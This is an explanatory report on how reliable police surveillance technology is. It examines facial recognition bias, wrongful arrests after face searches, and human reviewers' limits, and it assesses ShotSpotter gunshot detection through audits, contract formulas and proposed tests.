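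According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, Tony Mansfield, a scientist at the laboratory, told members of Parliament that the system showed bias against Black people at lower thresholds. He did not believe the police used such settings.

The Met was already using the product's default threshold of 0.6 when the results came out, ID Tech Wire reported, and it was still using 0.6 in 2024–25, according to POST. It could therefore accept the finding without changing its threshold or losing any alerts. The finding also has limits, because a test with few errors can easily miss a difference between groups. The laboratory recorded only one false positive at 0.62 and none at 0.64.

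The same study found no difference between groups when the NEC software searched stored images, according to Science & Technology in Policing. The forces published that result in April 2023, months before the Home Office commissioned its test of the national database. Police therefore had evidence that NEC's software could search stored images without the differences between groups that the laboratory later found in Cognitec's.

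Essex Police paused live facial recognition in response to potential accuracy and bias risks it had identified, before the data protection regulator audited the force, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In March 2026 the regulator was still working with the force to make sure it addressed those risks.

Pausing deployments in Essex was an easier decision than suspending the national search would have been. The pause didn't affect any other force, and Essex officers could still look for wanted people in other ways. Suspending the national search would have taken it away from every force at once, and the chiefs who decided were answering to the forces that wanted more leads.

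No national limit on errors required Essex to act. In February 2026, Jones told Parliament that the Home Office had not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications for live facial recognition. Police can therefore decide how much error to accept after they have seen the results and know how many leads they would lose under a stricter standard.

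## Whether human review stops false matches from becoming arrests

Human review evidently rejects most false matches, but some have still put innocent people in jail, in one case for more than five months. In the best-documented arrests, an examiner, a witness or a judge approved a match without any evidence from outside the face search. Review is much more effective when somebody checks a fact that doesn't depend on the software, such as where the person was at the time of the crime.

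### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), in the New York Times, describes how the investigation led to Robert Williams. An employee of the shop's security contractor watched the surveillance video and sent a copy to the police. In March 2019, an examiner at the Michigan State Police took a grainy still from the video, showing a heavyset man in a baseball cap, and ran it against the state's photographs. The examiner chose Williams's driver's license photo from the results and sent it to Detroit in a report marked, in capital letters, as not a positive identification.

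Detroit police then put the license photo in a line-up with five others and showed the line-up to the contractor's employee, who had never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams, and a magistrate approved an arrest warrant. Williams later alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

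In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face recognition match. During questioning, Williams held the still next to his face, and one detective said the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks after the arrest.

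The examiner, the contractor's employee and the magistrate could each have stopped the case. But the examiner and the employee both compared Williams's photo with the same poor footage, and the magistrate depended on the detective's account. Nobody had checked where Williams was on the day of the theft.

Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, blamed sloppy detective work. Vice reported that Craig also told a public meeting in June 2020 that the software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96% of the time. That figure was an estimate, not a measurement, but if it was roughly right, staff needed to reject about 24 of every 25 suggestions.

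### Why a line-up adds so little

A photo line-up normally tests a suspicion that police formed in some other way. Suppose detectives suspect a man because his car was near the scene. If he is innocent, there is no reason he should look like the culprit, so a witness who is guessing is no more likely to pick him than any of the other five people in the line-up.

A face search removes this protection because the software has picked out, from thousands or millions of people, someone who looks very much like the person in the picture. The other five people in the lineup only have to fit a general description, so even an honest witness with a good memory may well choose the lookalike. "In essence, what you've done is used a computer to create a rigged lineup," Philip Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, said in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

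In the line-up experiment by Argueta and colleagues described earlier, students picked an innocent lookalike in 8% of line-ups with the smallest gallery and 20% with the largest. Suppose that witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time when he is present, and that a suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty before the line-up. If the witness picks him, that chance rises to 65% with the smallest gallery but only 43% with the largest. The 60% and 20% are invented, but a pick is weaker evidence with the larger gallery whatever values are used. Michigan's gallery was about 2,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiment.

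The problem was worse for Williams because the "witness" had seen the thief only on video. Her choice was therefore a second opinion on the picture the software had already compared.

Detroit police wrongly arrested at least two other people after face searches. One was Porcha Woodruff, who was heavily pregnant in 2023 when police accused her of taking part in a carjacking. The carjacker was not visibly pregnant, according to Michigan Public, so Woodruff's appearance should have raised doubts. All three people were Black, according to the ACLU of Michigan, whose *Facial Recognition* page attributes each arrest to a line-up based on a face search.

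### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 in June 2024 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and agreed to new rules. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the full agreement, in which the city did not admit liability. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

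Under the new rules, officers can't arrest someone, or request a warrant, on the basis of a face search and a line-up alone. They need additional evidence that is independent and reliable, such as DNA or phone data. They also need an independent reason to suspect a person before they can hold a line-up at all. For four years, the city can't weaken several safeguards for the line-up itself:

- The witness must have seen the crime.
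- The officer who runs the line-up must not know which person is the suspect.
- The witness sees the photographs one at a time.
- The line-up can't include the photograph that the face search returned.
- Officers can't tell the witness that they used face recognition.

Police may still include a different photograph of the same person. This helps somewhat, because the software selected the first one for its resemblance to the culprit, and another picture of an innocent person may look less similar.

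The department can now run a face search only for violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, so it could not run one for a theft of watches. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead. Their approval is probably a weaker safeguard than the rule on independent evidence, because they and the first examiner all look at the same two photographs and may be fooled by the same resemblance.

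Officers must attach the lead report to any warrant request, which gives the judge information that a detective might otherwise leave out. The report must list any edits the police made to the probe image and anything in the image that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light or an awkward angle. It must also give the date of the matching photograph and the number of other pictures of that person in the gallery. If the gallery has five pictures of a man and the software ranked only the oldest one highly, the match is weaker than it looks. The report must also include a warning that a result "will always be false when the suspect does not have a photo" in the gallery.

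In its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), the ACLU calls these rules the best practices in the nation for departments that insist on using the technology, although it considers any police use deeply problematic. The rules apply only to Detroit, and the later cases below come from other places.

### Four later arrests

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent longer in jail than anyone else described here. In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota. Investigators used face recognition, which returned Lipps as a possible match. In July, US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail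 before officers took her to North Dakota to face eight felony charges. She was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home, car and dog.

Lipps is suing Fargo and a detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. She alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not match the description of the woman on the surveillance footage, and that the department had no policy or training on face recognition. She also says that police in neighboring West Fargo considered the match too weak to support charges. Lipps still has to prove these allegations.

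One of them describes an error that no accuracy test would catch. Lipps says that the probe image was the photograph on the fake identity card, and that Heck did not disclose this. A forger can put anyone's face on a card, so if the photograph did not show the thief, the software could have matched it perfectly and still led police to the wrong person. A reviewer who compared the two faces would also have approved the match, because catching the error required comparing the card with the woman in the bank.

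Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, accused Robert Dillon (CBS News gives his first name as Richard) of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away. Police used a face recognition match as the key evidence against this alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The authorities later cleared Dillon, who in June 2026 joined an ACLU lawsuit against the police department and others. Police should test a match against independent facts such as an alibi, but here they used the match to dismiss Dillon's alibi.

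In September 2023, a casino's face recognition system in Reno, Nevada, identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned, and its security staff called the police. Killinger had a driver's license in his own name, but the officer suspected it was false and arrested him without a warrant or a detective's involvement. Fingerprints at the jail later confirmed Killinger's identity, and he sued. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that the city's liability depends on how it trained its officers. Reno's police had not chosen the software, set its threshold or picked the photographs in its gallery, so no acceptance test of their own tools would have covered it. The department could still have taught officers what to do when someone else's system contradicts an identity document.

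The fourth arrest was in Kentucky, where police accused Alain Vizcay Osorio of check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. In his complaint, Osorio says the Florence Police Department already had a policy of treating face recognition results only as leads. He alleges that the detective, Ryan Kilmer, failed to verify his identity properly. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

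In each of these cases, police could have found the evidence that cleared the person (bank records, an alibi or fingerprints) before the arrest. This supports the security industry's argument that the wrongful arrests were failures of investigation. It also counts against the industry's main remedy, a written policy, since Florence reportedly had one and the arrest happened anyway.

### The Kentucky ruling

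On November 6, 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law, and Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. Meredith ruled that Kilmer did not have this immunity at this stage of the case.

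When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Kilmer relied on the match alone, and Kilmer can still dispute that claim. Other federal judges don't have to follow a district judge's ruling, although lawyers in similar cases will cite this one.

The principle is also narrow. Police who add a line-up to a match, as they did in Detroit, can say they have corroborated it. Judges will have to decide whether a witness's choice of a computer-selected lookalike counts as corroboration. If they decide it does, the Kentucky ruling would do little to help someone like Williams.

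Meredith's comments on the warrant may have more practical effect. The judge wrote that there was "good reason" to believe Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. Williams and Lipps also say that detectives left out information about the face search. A judge's approval is a useful check only if the judge knows that the case began with a computer's suggestion, which picture the police used and what else they found. Detectives who may have to pay damages have a reason to include these details.

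### How well people match strangers' faces

Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people are not good at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger, although they easily recognize friends and relatives even in terrible photographs. *The Glasgow Face Matching Test* (Burton, White and McNeill, 2010) used pairs of clear, front-facing photographs taken minutes apart with different cameras. On the 40 hardest pairs, 194 people were right 81% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%. A detective usually has to compare a worse picture with a gallery photo that may be years old.

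Regular practice at comparing faces doesn't seem to help much. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White, Richard Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to check photographs against people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They did no better than students on a comparable test, and officers with long experience were no more accurate than new ones. Some officers were very accurate, however, so an agency could improve its results by testing staff before assigning them to compare faces.

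Reviewing a candidate list is harder than comparing two pictures because the software fills the list with similar faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists that a real passport system had generated. Students made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily performed about the same, while specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. White and colleagues concluded that human error could halve the accuracy an agency would expect from a benchmark.

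The most thorough comparison of different groups is *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), by Phillips, Yates and colleagues. They gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs and asked them to rate how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The scores below can be read as the chance that someone rates a pair showing the same person higher than a pair showing different people, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

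| Group | People tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers (trained for quicker, less detailed work) | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognizers (untrained people with exceptional natural ability) | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The best algorithm in the study, from 2017, scored 0.96. Training and selection clearly make a difference, and a reviewer from the top group is a much better safeguard than an ordinary officer. But the examiners had three months for the 20 comparisons and could use their professional tools, while a police operator may have a long queue and a few minutes for each search. Scores also varied widely within every group, and some students outscored some examiners, so a reviewer's job title doesn't guarantee accuracy.

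Phillips and colleagues also averaged one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm, and the combination was more accurate than two examiners together. This is good evidence for Erickson and Merkle's claim that software and human verification are more accurate together than separately. But the examiners made their judgments without seeing the algorithm's answer, whereas police reviewers see the candidate list first, and often the similarity scores too.

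### How the computer's answer affects the reviewer

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, measured how knowing an earlier answer from a person or a computer affects reviewers' judgments. They asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some saw a label saying that a computer had judged the pair to be the same person or different people, some saw the same labels attributed to a human, and others saw no label. The labels moved the ratings by a full step on the response scale.

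The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers needed before they called a pair a match, but not how well they told true pairs from false ones. When a pair was labeled "same", they accepted weaker resemblances, so they would approve more correct matches and more wrong ones. Labels attributed to a human had the same effect, even though the volunteers said they trusted people less on this task. Warning staff not to trust computers may therefore do little good, because the problem comes from knowing an earlier answer, whether a computer or a person gave it.

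The order of a candidate list can also influence specialists. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) tested this with fingerprints by adding altered lists to the normal casework of 23 examiners, who made more than 55,000 comparisons. The examiners were more likely to identify the wrong print when it was near the top of the list, and more likely to overlook the right one when it was near the bottom. Face searches also give a person a ranked list to judge, although the study did not test them.

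An agency could reduce these effects cheaply. It could shuffle the candidates and hide their scores, so that the reviewer doesn't know which face the software ranked highest. It could also give the second reviewer the chosen face mixed with several rejected ones, without saying which one the first reviewer picked. Reviewers would still need evidence from outside the search, because the software selected all the faces for their resemblance.

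### What British inspectors found

In its summary of the Cognitec test in December 2025, the Home Office said the police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from the algorithm's bias. It also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine how the forces used retrospective searches.

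According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a search result was "intelligence rather than evidence", or that they had to make further enquiries before taking action against someone. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action. Users had also uploaded unsuitable images, including blurred ones and ones with more than one face. Police did not always log their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology: 291,341 UK police searches* (2026), an article by the face recognition vendor CaraComp. Without a record, neither a supervisor nor the person arrested can find out later why police suspected that person.

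These findings contradict the Home Office's assurance, at least for some investigators. A safeguard can't be reliable if some staff don't know it exists. But words such as "some" and "a small number" don't show how common the failures were, and the reported findings don't include an error rate for the operators who review the lists.

Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, replied that police were committed to using the searches ethically and proportionately. He welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". Pete Fussey, who observed the Metropolitan Police trials, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny of AI systems.

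CaraComp reports that police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% of them, about 215,000, returned a list of one or more possible matches. At the Scottish rate of useful results given earlier, about 4,400 of those lists would have produced a match or lead. Even at several times that rate, operators would have had to reject the great majority of lists. If they had mistakenly approved a face from 1% of the other 211,000, investigators would have received about 2,100 false leads that year.

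In 2025 the inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to require a search of the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). Such a rule would help police solve some crimes they would otherwise give up on. It would also add searches in cases where officers have little other evidence to check a match against. Investigators in those cases are also the most tempted to believe a match.

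ICO data protection audits of five forces found better compliance for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This suggests that retrospective searches get less attention. Live deployments are public and controversial, while people whose faces are in the gallery don't see the searches police run from an office.

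### What the number of known cases can show

By June 2026, CBS News had counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States. Supporters of the technology compare totals like this with the number of searches. Clearview AI's chief executive told the BBC in March 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches with its product alone. A dozen wrongful arrests in a million searches would be about one in 83,000, which seems very low.

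That calculation uses the wrong denominator, because most searches never lead to an arrest. If 2% of the million searches did, twelve wrongful arrests out of 20,000 would be about one in 1,700. If only one wrongful arrest in ten also became public, the rate would be about one in 170. The 2% and the one in ten are guesses, but nobody has published figures good enough to replace them, and reasonable guesses can change the answer by a factor of hundreds.

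Many cases probably never become public. Defendants often don't know that police used face recognition, so they can't challenge it or tell a reporter about it. Some may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence. If prosecutors drop a weak case, the defendant may never learn why police suspected them. *Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation by MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, examined records from 23 American police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a face recognition match without any other evidence connecting them to the crime. Many of those people may have been guilty, but the practice extended beyond a few notorious cases.

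The known cases also have unusually strong proof of innocence. Lipps was 1,200 miles from the crime, Dillon was 300 miles away, and Osorio could show that he wasn't at the bank. A false match with someone who lives near the crime and was home alone at the time would be much harder to expose. Such cases may be common, because many police galleries consist mainly of local custody photographs.

Detroit may have more known wrongful arrests because its police made more mistakes. The ACLU of Michigan describes the city's police as having been among the nation's worst abusers of the technology. But wrongful arrests may also have been easier to discover there, because Williams's lawyers obtained internal records and publicity about the first case may have helped later victims recognize what had happened to them. Other cities may have had just as many wrongful arrests that went undiscovered because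 nobody looked for them.

The audit in the Detroit settlement is a better way to find out whether human review works than waiting for lawsuits. The department agreed to review every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a face recognition lead came before an arrest or a warrant. Auditors had to record whether police held a line-up and what independent evidence they had, and the department had to notify the prosecutor if there was none. Because the audit covers every such case, it can be used to calculate a rate of unsupported arrests for one city. This isn't the rate of mistaken arrests, since police can arrest the right person on poor evidence, but unsupported arrests are the most likely to include the mistakes.

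A force could test its reviewers by planting pictures of volunteers among the searches they normally review, as an operational test would. If the volunteers are not in the gallery, any match a reviewer approves for these pictures is a known mistake, and a few hundred such searches would show roughly how often an innocent person's name reaches an investigator. The force could then compare reviewers, check whether training helps, and check whether hiding the scores makes a difference.

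## Whether gunshot detection can be tested without a record of every shot

A city can test how well a gunshot detector picks up gunfire by firing test shots. Finding out how many everyday alerts are real is much harder, because officers usually find no victim, casings or witness. The sound may have been a firework, or someone may have fired from a car and driven off with the casings. Missed shots are even harder to count because police learn of them only if someone calls 911, an officer is nearby or a victim turns up.

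Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts. Police find evidence of gunfire after 90 of them and report five to the vendor as mistakes. The vendor can call the system 99.5% accurate because it knows of only five errors, while a critic can say that only 9% of alerts were confirmed. Both figures fit the same records, but the vendor counts the 905 unresolved alerts as gunfire and the critic counts none of them. The true share of alerts that were gunfire could be anywhere from 9% to 99.5%, and neither figure covers the shots the system missed.

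### The 97% claim

SoundThinking claims that its ShotSpotter system is 97% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and it paid a consulting firm to check. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers 672,496 alerts sent to customers from 2019 to 2021 and reports 97.69% accuracy and a 0.36% false positive rate. A second commissioned report, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), reports 97.63% accuracy for 2022.

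The company relies on police departments to report suspected mistakes, then reviews each incident and decides what happened. It may conclude that it reported gunfire when there was none, dismissed a real shot, failed to detect one, or placed one more than 25 meters from its true position. It may also decide that the department was wrong, or that the shot was of a kind the system isn't meant to detect, such as one fired indoors. Edgeworth compared the company's list of alerts and its rulings on errors with the monthly summaries that customers receive, and recalculated the rate. It did not request recordings or evidence from the scenes. The audit therefore confirms the company's arithmetic, but it still counts an alert as correct if nobody complained about it.

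Edgeworth's calculation has a category for false positives, so a University of Michigan fact sheet (2022) isn't quite right that the 97% figure ignores them altogether. But a department can report a false positive only if it learns what made the noise, so it has none to report when officers find an empty street.

Edgeworth considered whether some customers report too few errors. It removed the tenth of customers who reported least, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This check compares customers only with each other, so it would miss the problem if nearly all of them left most false alerts unreported. New York's records suggest that they might. In June 2023, the city's police classified 47 of 940 alerts (5%) as unfounded, meaning that officers found an innocent cause such as firecrackers. That rate is about 14 times Edgeworth's. One month in one city can't represent the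 whole country, especially a month shortly before the July 4 fireworks.

On its website, SoundThinking cites the 0.5% figure in answer to whether the company or its customers have ever tested ShotSpotter for false alerts. That figure is a rate of accepted complaints, whereas a test would have involved playing or making other loud noises near the sensors. End Police Surveillance's *Research Findings*, published by the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law organization, states that no one has empirically studied how easily other noises trigger false alerts. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company largely skipped the validation testing and error-rate analysis expected of developers of forensic methods.

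### What police found after the alerts

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, covers 50,176 alerts to which the city sent officers between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no outcome on file raises the share to 10.9%. The higher figure is probably fairer, because many of the alerts without an outcome may be second entries for the same incident. The inspector general had kept 8,379 records that dispatchers had tagged as duplicates, almost the same number as had no outcome.

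Lawyers at the MacArthur Justice Center had published a similar analysis three months earlier, in a brief supporting a criminal defendant who wanted a hearing on ShotSpotter's reliability. They found that 85.6% of alerts led to no criminal case report of any kind. ABC7 Chicago's *No crimes reported by Chicago police after 86% of ShotSpotter gunfire alerts* reached the same result with 37,763 alerts. The three analyses agree closely, but they amount to one finding because all used one city's records over overlapping periods.

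The New York City Comptroller, who audits city agencies, sampled eight months of 2022 and 2023. The resulting *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) counts an alert as confirmed if police found a weapon, casings, video, a witness or a victim, made an arrest on the spot, or received a 911 call reporting the shooting.

| Analysis | Period | Alerts | What was counted | Share |
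|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth Analytics | 2019–2021, all customers | 672,496 | No error that police reported and the company accepted | 97.69% |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | January 2020–May 2021 | 50,176 | Evidence of a gun crime | 9.1% |
| MacArthur Justice Center | July 2019–April 2021 | About 47,000 | Any criminal case report | 14.4% |
| New York City Comptroller | Eight months in 2022–2023 | 940 in June 2023 | Confirmed shooting | 8–20% |

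In the June 2023 figures, police confirmed 122 alerts as gunfire, ruled out 47 and could not decide about the other 771. The share of alerts that were real could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if all the undecided alerts were false, to 95%, if they were all gunfire.

New York's police reject confirmed shootings as a measure, arguing that the records contain only what officers found on their first visit and that evidence may turn up later. The objection is reasonable, but the department doesn't record later confirmations, so nobody can tell how much difference they make. If detectives went back to 200 randomly chosen unconfirmed alerts the next day to look for casings and ask for video, they would get a much better estimate of how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire, although they would still miss shots that left no trace.

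### How many shots nobody reports

SoundThinking defended ShotSpotter in New York as it had in San Francisco, by pointing to unreported gunfire. In its formal response to the audit, the company cited a police report that 75% to 80% of shots-fired incidents in New York never reach 911 (SoundThinking, 2024). It argued that each unreported incident deprives police of the chance to help a victim or collect evidence. The company also published a defense titled *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024). William Bratton was New York's police commissioner when the city first signed up for ShotSpotter in 2014.

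Edgeworth's reports open with a higher figure, 88%, from a 2016 Brookings Institution study of Washington, DC. The study used ShotSpotter's own data as the record of gunfire and found that only 12.4% of incidents led to a 911 call. If the system mistook a firework for a gun, usually nobody would call 911 about gunfire, so the firework would count as an unreported shooting. The 88% figure can't show that unconfirmed alerts were real gunfire, because the study counted them as gunfire to begin with.

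New York's audit gives a lower figure. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 33 (27%) had no 911 call. That percentage is probably too low, since a 911 call was one of the ways to confirm a shooting. But even 27% is a real benefit, because police would quite possibly not have known about those 33 shootings without the system.

### A target that false alerts help to meet

New York's police added a performance standard to the contract only when they renewed it in 2021, seven years after the first agreement. ShotSpotter had to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in each borough and locate it to within 25 meters. The standard excluded guns with silencers and the smallest calibers. If the system fell short in two months of a quarter, the city got a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough. The contract calculates performance as follows:

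performance = alerts ÷ (alerts + shootings the system missed + shootings it wrongly dismissed)

False alerts raise the company's score. In February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 confirmed shootings and wrongly dismissed another five, so it scored 105 out of 135, or 78%. If it had sent 165 more alerts that month, all for fireworks, it would have scored 270 out of 300, or the 90% that the contract required. End Police Surveillance argues that ShotSpotter's contracts reward the company for over-reporting. New York's formula does, though nobody has shown that the company took advantage of it.

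The formula is also inconsistent, because it counts every alert but only confirmed misses. In 2022, ShotSpotter sent 1,518 alerts in Manhattan and missed 213 confirmed shootings, for a score of 88%. If 20% of those alerts were confirmed shootings, the highest monthly share in the auditors' sample, the system would have detected 304 of 517 confirmed shootings, or 59%.

The system did worst in Manhattan, where it missed its target in 30 of 41 months up to December 2022. The company blamed street noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem. The other boroughs met the target throughout 2022, and all five did in the first half of 2023. But because of the formula, the city can't tell from those passing scores how much of the confirmed gunfire the system caught.

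### Live-fire trials

Test shots avoid this problem because the testers know when and where they fired. The earliest well-known trial took place in the 1990s in Redwood City, California, in a neighborhood of about one square mile where residents often fired guns in celebration. Researchers fired blanks at chosen spots within range of eight rooftop ShotSpotter sensors. The system detected 80% of the shots and located 72% of them, with a margin of error of 25 feet. It performed much worse with a submachine gun than with a pistol or shotgun.

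The result doesn't show how well today's product works, because that product has different software and human reviewers. Blanks are also harder to detect than live rounds, so the 80% may have understated how well the system detected live gunfire even then. According to *Technological Approaches to Controlling Random Gunfire*, accuracy was part of the trial, but the main purpose was to learn whether the system was useful for policing that tackles recurring local problems.

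A live-fire test would be a good way to check the terms of New York's contract. Testers could fire ordinary ammunition outdoors from known points in each borough, including the noisy, built-up streets of Harlem, and count how many shots the system located to within 25 meters. The contract instead relies on police to discover missed shootings and report them to the company.

Even a good live-fire trial doesn't measure false alarms, because the testers only fire guns. To measure them, the testers would also need to set off fireworks, make an engine backfire and use a nail gun. The vendor's reviewers shouldn't know that a test is under way, since a listener who expects gunfire is more likely to hear it. Police would have to know about the test for safety, but they could keep the schedule from the vendor.

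Testers would then have two error rates but still not know what share of alerts in a given neighborhood are real, because that share also depends on how many gunshots and other loud bangs occur there. Suppose a system detects 90% of gunshots and mistakes 2% of other loud bangs for gunfire. In a neighborhood with 300 shots and 10,000 other bangs a year, it would send 270 correct alerts and 200 false ones, so 57% would be real. In a safer neighborhood with the same number of other bangs but only 30 shots, it would send 27 correct alerts and 200 false ones, so 12% would be real. A detector that works acceptably in the worst-affected streets could therefore send mostly false alerts if a city extended it to safer ones.

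Police could also estimate how many shootings both ShotSpotter and callers miss by comparing alerts with calls. In June 2023, callers in New York reported 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings that had triggered an alert, or 73%. Suppose callers also reported 20 shootings that ShotSpotter missed (an invented number), for a total of 109. If callers reported 73% of all shootings, there were about 149. Alerts and calls together account for 142, so both missed about seven. The real number would probably be higher, because a long burst of fire on a busy street is more likely to be both detected and reported, while a single shot in an empty lot may be neither.

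### Response times, survival and crime

A city may not need to know how accurate the alerts are if it can show that they help. Response time is the easiest benefit to measure. New York's auditors found that in June 2023 officers took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds to arrive after a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. The difference had appeared to be five minutes in publicly available data, but those data compared the alerts with all critical 911 calls, including robberies and burglaries.

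Police replied that the true gap is larger because people hesitate before they call. Response times for 911 calls do leave out that delay, but response times for alerts also leave out the average of 43 seconds the company took to send each one. Measured from the gunshot, the system's advantage is 55 seconds plus the time the caller takes to dial. If the caller waits a minute, the advantage is nearly two minutes, which could matter to someone who is bleeding.

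Results elsewhere differ. In Detroit, researchers found no meaningful effect on response times, according to the University of Michigan (2026). *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports an internal police evaluation of FireFLY, a rival system, in which response times in the targeted areas fell from 18 minutes to 12. The department installed most of its sensors as it opened two real-time crime centers, where staff can direct officers using live information, so the centers may explain part of the drop.

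Faster responses also take up officers' time. New York's police spent 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts they ruled out or could not confirm, assuming only one officer went to each. A 2020 study of St. Louis, which the Chicago inspector general cites, found that police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% after the city installed ShotSpotter, while 911 calls about shots fell by about 30%. The study found no significant reduction in crime. Residents may have stopped calling because they assumed the sensors would alert police, in which case the system partly replaced a free source of information.

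There is little evidence on whether gunshot detection saves lives. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (Trujillo, Perhala and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research as showing better hospital response times in some settings, but little evidence of an improvement in gun violence or arrests. A 2021 study of 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. If the system often saved lives, gun homicides should have fallen, but sensors usually cover only part of a county, so a county-level study could easily miss a modest number of lives saved.

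New York's 2021 renewal added $22 million for three years, or about $610,000 a month. That is about $18,500 for each of the 33 confirmed shootings in June 2023 that had no 911 call. This would be good value if several of those shootings had left someone wounded and alone, but not if most were shots into the air. The audit doesn't break them down that way, although police could do so from their own files.

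Alerts can also change how officers treat people who have done nothing. The Chicago inspector general matched 1,056 alerts to at least one recorded stop of a person, and officers recovered a gun in 152 of those cases. Other stop reports mentioned how often alerts occurred in the area, but no particular alert. The inspector general concluded that frequent alerts had changed how some officers saw the people there. If many of the alerts were false, officers became more suspicious of those people partly because of noises such as fireworks and traffic.

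### Contract decisions up to December 2026

Most of the cities that voted recently have kept the technology. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew ShotSpotter for $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the contract expired, but the sensors were still running in August while the city negotiated a new one, according to Bianchi and Lennon's *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all* (2026). Springfield, Illinois, withdrew a three-year, $1.1 million renewal in September because the mayor wanted changes to the agreement. The council was due to consider it again in October, according to Gardner Lara's *City Council to weigh ShotSpotter renewal* (2026).

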